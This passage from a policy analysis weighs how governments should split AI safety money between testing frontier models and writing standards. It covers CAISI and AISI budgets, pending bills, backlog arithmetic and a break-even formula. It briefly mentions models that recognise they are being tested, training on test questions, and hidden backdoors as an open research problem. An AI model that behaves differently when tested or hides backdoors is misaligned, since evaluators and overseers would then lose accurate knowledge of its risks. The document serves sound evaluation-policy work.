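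More recently, officials asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two unnamed former officials cited in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Critics fear that the White House could change or tone down findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence, and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since an office that can win money for the centre can also put pressure on it. This is another reason to settle the publication rules in advance, including who may change a finding.

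In September, Trump also asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration hasn't said how it will monitor them. A testing centre could do some of that monitoring, but the public would learn little unless the centre published its findings.

### NIST's separate test programme

NIST launched another set of AI tests, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. A different part of the agency, the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, runs it. Participation is voluntary. According to Bennet's (2026) *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*, some organisations supply data for a test and others supply models, and NIST keeps the test data hidden so that developers can't train on it.

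The programme has four phases. In the first phase, NIST is running three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and accepting very few other tests or models while it works out how to collaborate with outsiders. It plans to add a small number of tests and models in the second phase.

This programme is closer to NIST's face recognition tests than to CAISI's work on hacking and weapons. The tasks are narrow, several developers can take the same test, and NIST can add another model without assembling a red team. If it works, the programme could produce the sort of data that standards committees need, but it won't show whether a frontier model is dangerous. Its cost is hard to find because NIST's 2027 budget request has no separate line for it.

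### What unpublished tests are worth

A test can be useful even if its results aren't published. OpenAI fixed flaws in ChatGPT Agent that the American centre had reported privately, which benefited its users. Officials can also use unpublished results to decide whether to buy a model, or to warn the operators of power stations and banks. Publishing such results could do harm if attackers used them to find weaknesses.

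When a government doesn't publish its test results, the public loses most of the other benefits of testing. A hospital choosing between two models can't use the results to compare them. Other governments may have to repeat the test, and a standards committee can't find out which methods worked. A developer whose model did badly also has less reason to improve it than a carmaker with a poor crash rating, because the developer's customers don't know about the result.

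Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, because outside researchers can't point out that a token limit was too low or that a model recognised the test.

AISI publishes results on models from several developers, so the Federation of American Scientists overstates the case in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) when it says that AI safety claims still rely "entirely" on tests by companies or by assessors they choose. The claim is much closer to the truth for an American buyer who relies on American sources, and it becomes more accurate the longer CAISI goes without publishing results.

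The halt could also leave Congress with no agreed way to judge the extra $16 million for CAISSI. NIST's request includes only one measure of what the money would achieve, the number of reports on frontier models that the centre publishes. NIST expects eight reports in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029 with the increase, compared with four and five without it. The $16 million would therefore buy four more reports in 2027, at $4 million each, and seven more a year from 2029, at about $2.3 million each. These figures overstate the cost of a report, because the same staff would also do private tests and research. But if the centre publishes nothing, it will miss its only target, however well it does that other work.

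A partial solution is to publish the general findings and keep the dangerous details secret. The centre could publish the model's name, the subject of the test, the score with its margin of error and a comparison with other models, perhaps a few weeks after the developer had fixed any serious flaws. It could withhold the questions and the successful attacks. AISI already publishes some results in roughly this way. For classified tests, a second laboratory with security clearance could check the method and tell Congress whether it was sound.

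Congress could also make publication a condition of the funding. Members began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and a condition in a spending bill would be harder to ignore than a letter.

### What Congress might fund

H.R. 9363, the bill that deals most directly with CAISSI, would establish the centre in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. The centre would evaluate risks to national and economic security and support voluntary standards, according to House Science Committee Republicans' *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. A legal basis would make it harder for a future administration to close the centre or change its purpose without asking Congress.

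The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in total. That is twice the 2026 appropriation but $7 million a year less than the administration has asked for. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He withdrew it because he thought it wasn't yet possible to know how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supports a higher figure.

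Obernolte was probably right that nobody knew the correct figure, but that is also a weakness of the $20 million figure. The committee could have asked the centre to price a list of tasks, such as testing every new model from four developers and retesting each one after a major update. Members could then have chosen how much testing they wanted.

On the same day, the committee approved several other bills that would give NIST work on standards and guidance. Among other tasks, NIST would run a pilot programme on documenting AI models, support standards for working out where digital content came from, and set up a voluntary programme to track flaws in AI systems. Another bill, H.R. 9341, would have it write guidelines on preparing government data for training models. These are mostly process standards, which NIST could start on without better tests of dangerous abilities. But each task needs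 staff, and if Congress doesn't add money for them, NIST will have to take people from its existing work. The $46 million requested for AI outside the centre would leave few people to spare.

The committee also voted 29–0 to put into law the National AI Research Resource, which gives academic researchers access to computing power, data and tools. This is public support for AI research in general, but the researchers choose what to study, so a budget-holder shouldn't count all of it as spending on safety.

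Two broader proposals would put standards and testing into the same law. Representative Ted Lieu's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) has a section on standards, testing and evaluations that begins with the centre. *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives), a discussion draft from Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would set up a programme for AI testbeds and international coalitions to align standards. It would also override many state AI laws, which makes it much more contentious than H.R. 9363, and the dispute over state laws could hold up money for the centre.

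The current Congress ends in early January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced, and an authorisation alone wouldn't give CAISI any money.

### The European Union, Canada and Asia

The figures outside Britain and the US mostly date from the launch of each programme, so some governments may now be spending more.

The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as people who could test a model. That year the European Commission invited bids for about €9.1 million of outside help with evaluations over three years. The evaluation subjects included chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control over AI systems.

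That is about €3 million a year, a little less than the Commission's €4.2 million a year in grants for standards work of all kinds. Both figures are well below the full cost, because the first excludes the AI Office's own staff and the second excludes what companies spend on the experts they lend to the standards committees. The EU can get a lot of standards work for little public money because its law gives companies a reason to want the standards.

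Canada is one of the few countries with separate figures for the two kinds of spending. In 2024, it promised its AI Safety Institute C$50 million over five years, some of which pays for outside research. In 2021, it gave the Standards Council of Canada C$8.6 million over five years to develop AI standards and encourage companies to use them. That averages C$10 million a year for the institute and C$1.7 million for standards, or about six to one. The two programmes overlapped for only part of that time, because the standards money was due to run out in March 2026.

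Japan focuses more on guidance and coordination. Its AI Safety Institute, which opened in February 2024 within a government technology agency, coordinates work from several ministries. In its first year it published a guide to evaluating AI safety and another on red teaming, so companies could use its methods before it had a large testing team.

Singapore is harder to classify. Its government created AI Verify, a framework and software tools that companies can use to test their own systems, which is close to what Warner wanted. But its AI safety institute is a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. The government set up the centre in 2022 with S$50 million for research on trustworthy technology in general.

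India's institute, announced in January 2025, is a network of universities and other partners that research particular problems, rather than a single laboratory. When the government approved its five-year AI programme in 2024, it set aside only about ₹20 crore (roughly $2.4 million), or 0.2% of the total, for "safe and trusted AI". With that much funding, India could contribute to international test methods, particularly for Indian languages, but it couldn't test each new frontier model itself.

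## Working out a division, with numbers

The right division depends on how many models need testing, what each test costs and who else can do the testing, so one government's division may not suit another. The most detailed public estimate of these costs is for CAISI, the American centre. IFP, a Washington think tank, based it on conversations with people at leading evaluation organisations and on staffing levels at AISI and similar bodies.

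### What a testing centre costs

IFP priced two versions of the centre. The limited version would cost $26 million a year and would run basic evaluations and write baseline standards. The full version would cost $84 million a year and would do all the work on preparing for advanced AI that the Trump administration asked of the centre in its AI Action Plan. In both, each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, which is a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs. IFP uses this rate for all staff, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior specialists.

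The full version has four areas of work.

| Work area | Yearly cost | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5m | 7% |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6m | 47% |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7m | 26% |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | $10.2m | 20% |

These add up to $52 million, enough for about 149 people. IFP then adds one support employee for every six to ten technical staff and another 10% for overhead. On top of that, it adds 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. Those rates give a total of $74–79 million, so they don't fully explain the $84 million.

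Developing and running evaluations, along with some standards work, takes 74% of the $52 million. The centre would probably be mainly a testing body, since IFP expects most of its early technical work to go into building tests. But two of the four areas, which together cost $34.8 million, include standards, and the published categories don't show how much of that money standards would get. It could be anywhere from a few per cent of the $52 million to more than half. Judging the division would require separate figures for building tests and writing standards.

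IFP also assumes that tests, once built, "can run for many years" before they need major updates, so the people who built them can move on to other work. This looks too optimistic for tests of hacking, given how quickly Mythos Preview mastered AISI's longest tasks. A set of tests that takes $3 million to build costs $1 million a year if it lasts three years, but $6 million a year if it has to be replaced every six months. At that rate, the centre could never move the people who build its tests to other work.

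Two other estimates help show which costs are uncertain. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, puts the yearly cost at $59.2 million. That pays for 100 staff at about $342,000 each, $5 million of computing, and $20 million of contracts, grants, events and travel. The two think tanks almost agree on the cost of an employee, but outside work takes about a third of this budget and only about 8% of IFP's. The staff list includes ten experts to monitor Chinese Communist Party influence in models and ten people to liaise with companies and other governments, but has no separate line for standards.

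FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger centre with 80–150 technical staff. It would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, and would have a computing facility secure enough to hold developers' model weights. A centre that tests models on the developers' own computers can avoid much of this cost but can't run tests that need full access to the weights.

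### How a backlog grows

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose an institute has 20 evaluators who each work 45 weeks a year, and a full evaluation takes 30 person-weeks. The number it can complete in a year is

20 × 45 / 30 = 30

If 50 models arrive each year, the backlog grows by 20 a year. After three years, 60 models are waiting, which is two years' work, and most of them are probably out of date.

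Thirty person-weeks is only a rough guide, because real evaluations vary widely. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) completed an assessment 22 days later, on 8 July. That would be about 30 person-weeks for ten people working full-time, or about 15 for five. CDO Magazine reports that the centre completed more than 40 evaluations of frontier models while it was still called CAISI. It opened in late 2023, so that is probably between 15 and 25 a year.

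The institute in the example could stop its backlog growing by hiring 14 more evaluators, which would cost $4.9 million a year before support staff and computing. It could instead limit each evaluation to 18 person-weeks, but then it might miss abilities that take time to draw out. Evaluating fewer models would be the cheapest choice.

If it fully evaluates only the 20 most capable models, it uses 600 of its 900 person-weeks. Giving each of the other 30 a quick automated screening, at two person-weeks each, takes another 60. The remaining 240 are enough for 16 retests of half the usual length. This clears the backlog, but 30 models get only a screening.

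Those 30 may not be safe to ignore. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. A model outside the top 20 could therefore match one that alarmed officials half a year ago, and users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

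For this reason, the institute should choose models by what they can do in the screening rather than by rank. It could fully evaluate every model whose capabilities reach a level that has already caused concern, and set a lower level for models with open weights. But more models will reach any fixed level each year, so the institute would need more evaluators unless better defences made that level less dangerous.

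### When a standard costs government less

Warner's argument about costs can be written as a comparison between two bills. In the first, the government tests every model itself. In the second, it pays for a standard and lets outside assessors test the models that the standard covers, while its own staff repeat some of those tests and handle the models left over. The comparison needs seven quantities:

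- n is the number of models that need testing each year.
- e is the cost of one government test.
- F is the cost of writing the standard.
- T is the standard's useful life in years.
- A is the yearly cost of supervising the assessors.
- p is the share of models that the standard covers in practice.
- q is the share of covered models that the government spot-checks, as American regulators do with cars.

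Testing everything costs the government ne a year. With the standard, it pays

F/T + A + pqne + (1 − p)ne

The first term spreads the cost of writing the standard over its useful life. The third is the cost of spot checks, and the last is the cost of testing the models that the standard doesn't cover. Setting the two bills equal and solving for n gives the break-even number:

n = (F/T + A) / (p(1 − q)e)

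Above this number, the standard costs the government less.

Suppose the standard costs $6 million and lasts two years, supervision costs $2 million a year, the standard covers every model, and the government spot-checks one in five. A government test costs $0.25 million, which is roughly 30 person-weeks at IFP's rate plus some computing. The break-even number is (3 + 2) / (0.8 × 0.25) = 25 models a year.

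| Change from the first case | Break-even number of models a year |
|---|---|
| None | 25 |
| The standard lasts one year instead of two | 40 |
| The standard covers half the models | 50 |
| The government spot-checks half the covered models | 40 |
| Reviewing each assessor's report costs another $50,000 | 33 |

AISI has tested about 15 frontier systems a year, so even in the first case a standard wouldn't save it money. At 50 models a year, the government would save $5 million if the standard covered all of them and nothing if it covered half. The standard's useful life, T, starts only when assessors can use it. If the test is out of date by then, T is zero and the standard won't save money however many models are tested.

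The result is very different for products built on the models. Suppose a government tests customer-service chatbots at $20,000 per test. With the other figures unchanged, the break-even number is about 313, and there could easily be more chatbots than that. For 1,000 of them, the standard would cut the government's yearly bill from $20 million to $9 million. Warner's cost argument is therefore much stronger for ordinary AI products than for frontier models, although he was worried about a backlog of models.

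The formula leaves out the quality of the tests, so an assessor who misses half of a model's weaknesses counts as a full replacement for a government team that finds nearly all of them. A budget-holder who suspects a difference in quality could raise q, which raises the break-even number.

It also leaves out companies' costs. If outside assessors charge $0.25 million for each of 50 models, developers pay $12.5 million. The government's bill falls from $12.5 million to $7.5 million, but the total cost to the country rises from $12.5 million to $20 million. It may still be fair for developers to pay, since they profit from the models.

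The third omission is the knowledge a government gains by testing, which NIST drew on for its benchmark guide. A government that stops testing may save money for a year or two, but its next standard may then cost more to write and go out of date sooner because nobody on its staff has recent experience.

Counting savings abroad would also strengthen the case for standards. Companies and governments in other countries can use a published method for free, but what they save doesn't appear in this government's bill.

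### Three sample budgets

Three budgets are useful to plan for: the American centre's current $10 million, the $27 million requested for 2027, and IFP's $84 million. The divisions below are illustrative and assume 50 new models a year, the staff time used in the backlog example, and about $565,000 per technical employee. That last figure is $84 million divided by 149 people, so it includes support staff, contracts and computing.

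| Use | $10m budget | $27m budget | $84m budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and retesting models | $5m (50%) | $11m (41%) | $24m (29%) |
| Building tests and safety research | $2m (20%) | $8m (30%) | $30m (36%) |
| Standards and guidance | $2m (20%) | $4m (15%) | $12m (14%) |
| Supervising outside assessors | – | $2m (7%) | $10m (12%) |
| Reserve for urgent work | $1m (10%) | $2m (7%) | $8m (10%) |

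A budget of **$10 million** pays for about 18 technical staff. Nine of them could fully evaluate ten models and screen the other 40, with almost no time for retests. The money for standards pays for three or four people, who should write process guidance and provisional test guidance because those subjects are ready. A full standard like the one in the formula would cost $5 million a year including supervision, which is half the budget. NIST's list of the centre's work in 2026 includes both model assessments and guidance, so a small budget can pay for some of each.

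A centre this size should also use other people's tests where it can. IFP thinks industry already tests general abilities well, so the centre can leave most of that testing to companies. It could arrange more partnerships like the one behind DualChem. IFP also expects the energy and homeland security departments to help build tests related to weapons. Other agencies could pay the centre for evaluations they need.

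It would be risky for the Americans to spend the whole $10 million on standards and rely on AISI's results, because AISI can't always get access to new models. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites a report that in September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI got its access back after 17 days. An American centre without testers would have had nothing to contribute to that review. The case for relying on AISI's results is much stronger for a smaller country, which has little hope of early access anyway and could do more good with guidance and tests in its own languages.

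A budget of **$27 million** pays for about 48 technical staff. Twenty of them could do the 20 full evaluations, 16 retests and 30 screenings a year in the backlog example. The $4 million for standards would cover one full standard, at $3 million a year, and $1 million of guidance. The $2 million for supervision matches A in the formula, so the centre could find out whether outside assessors do good work before it depends on them.

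The government would be paying twice, because it would fund the standard and the supervision while still testing the leading models itself. It would save nothing until assessors took over some of the work, which could take years, or never happen if developers ignored the standard. The government needs its own results to judge the assessors' results, at least at first, but the double payment should have an end date. If assessors aren't doing useful tests after three years, for example, the centre should move the money for supervision back into testing.

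With **$84 million**, about 42 evaluators could test all 50 models fully and retest about half of them, leaving $30 million for building harder tests and for safety research. IFP identifies hidden backdoors in models and resistance to attack as open research problems that many more staff could work on. The budget would also pay for several standards at once.

The standard in the example could save at most $5 million a year on 50 models, about 6% of the budget, so cost is a poor reason to prefer standards at this size. The choice should depend mainly on who does the better tests and what the government needs to learn.

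Qualified staff would be hard to hire. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of federal pay scales at around $250,000, far below what AI companies pay. Federal hiring rules also make it hard for the Commerce Department to recruit quickly, according to FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. A centre that received $84 million at once might leave much of it unspent, as NIST did with its AI money in 2025, or fill posts with people who can't do the work. Congress could start with the $27 million division and release more as the centre fills its posts. Spending more on contracts would also help if the centre had enough experts to judge what it was buying.

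AISI's budget is close to $84 million, so Britain has a similar choice. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help set requirements for firms that check AI in critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service to certify the firms that meet them. That would leave much of the supervision to a body that already does this kind of work. They also warn AISI against overstretching its technical staff, and would rather it didn't become a research funder. Their view on funding is debatable, because some alignment research may have no other funder, but choosing and following projects does take specialists' time.

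### Signs that a division is failing

The institute should measure its backlog in person-weeks, because ten screenings are much less work than ten full evaluations. It should also record how long each model waits and why, because the right response to a growing backlog depends on the cause. If a developer hasn't granted access, more evaluators won't help, and the institute needs an agreement or a law. If models are waiting for staff, the institute should first screen more models and fully evaluate fewer. If models that pass the danger level are still waiting after that, money should move from standards to testing. A wait of more than a few months is a bad sign, since open-weight models may have caught up by then.

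**Few organisations use the standards.** Governments have little experience of measuring how widely standards are used. NIST published *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) only this January. Governments could start simply by comparing p, the share of models that assessors actually test to the standard, with the share the budget assumed. In the example above, the break-even number rises from 25 to 100 if the standard covers a quarter of the models instead of all.

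The correction depends on why people aren't using the standard. If they find the text confusing or expensive to apply, the government should pay for guidance and software. If they understand it but have no reason to use it, government buyers could require it in contracts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest using procurement this way to create steady demand for British assessors. If buyers don't want to require the standard either, it probably isn't worth revising, and the money should go elsewhere.

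**Tests can be out of date by the time they are published.** On SimpleBench, a set of basic reasoning questions, the leading score rose from 41.7% to 62.4% in 180 days of 2025, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*. A committee could easily take longer than that to agree on a first draft. The institute should run the best current models on a test just before publishing it. If they solve nearly everything, the test can still show whether weaker models have caught up, but it can't measure the strongest ones.

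The institute should then try the models on new questions of the same difficulty. If scores fall sharply, developers may have trained the models on the old questions, and fresh data like that in NIST's new test programme will help. If scores stay high, the models can reliably answer questions at this level, and the institute needs harder tasks. In both cases, money should move from drafting standards to building tests.

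**Staff can't check an assessor's work.** This is the hardest failure to notice, because an institute that accepts every report looks efficient. Two signs are that staff never disagree with an assessor and that they can't explain why an assessor chose a particular token limit or ignored a failed run. Spot checks help, but a small number can easily miss a problem. Suppose assessors test 25 models, one report in ten is seriously wrong, and staff repeat five of the tests. They have about a 41% chance of picking at least one bad report (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). With ten repeats, the chance rises to about 65%, and the break-even number rises from 25 to 33.

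To correct this, the institute should move money from supervision back into testing, so that the people who review reports also run several full evaluations a year. Requiring more paperwork from assessors wouldn't correct the problem. The reviewers could spend part of their testing time working alongside an assessor on a real model. The institute could also occasionally give them a report with planted mistakes. If the reviewers miss most of the mistakes, the institute should stop relying on assessors' results for decisions about dangerous models until its staff can do better.
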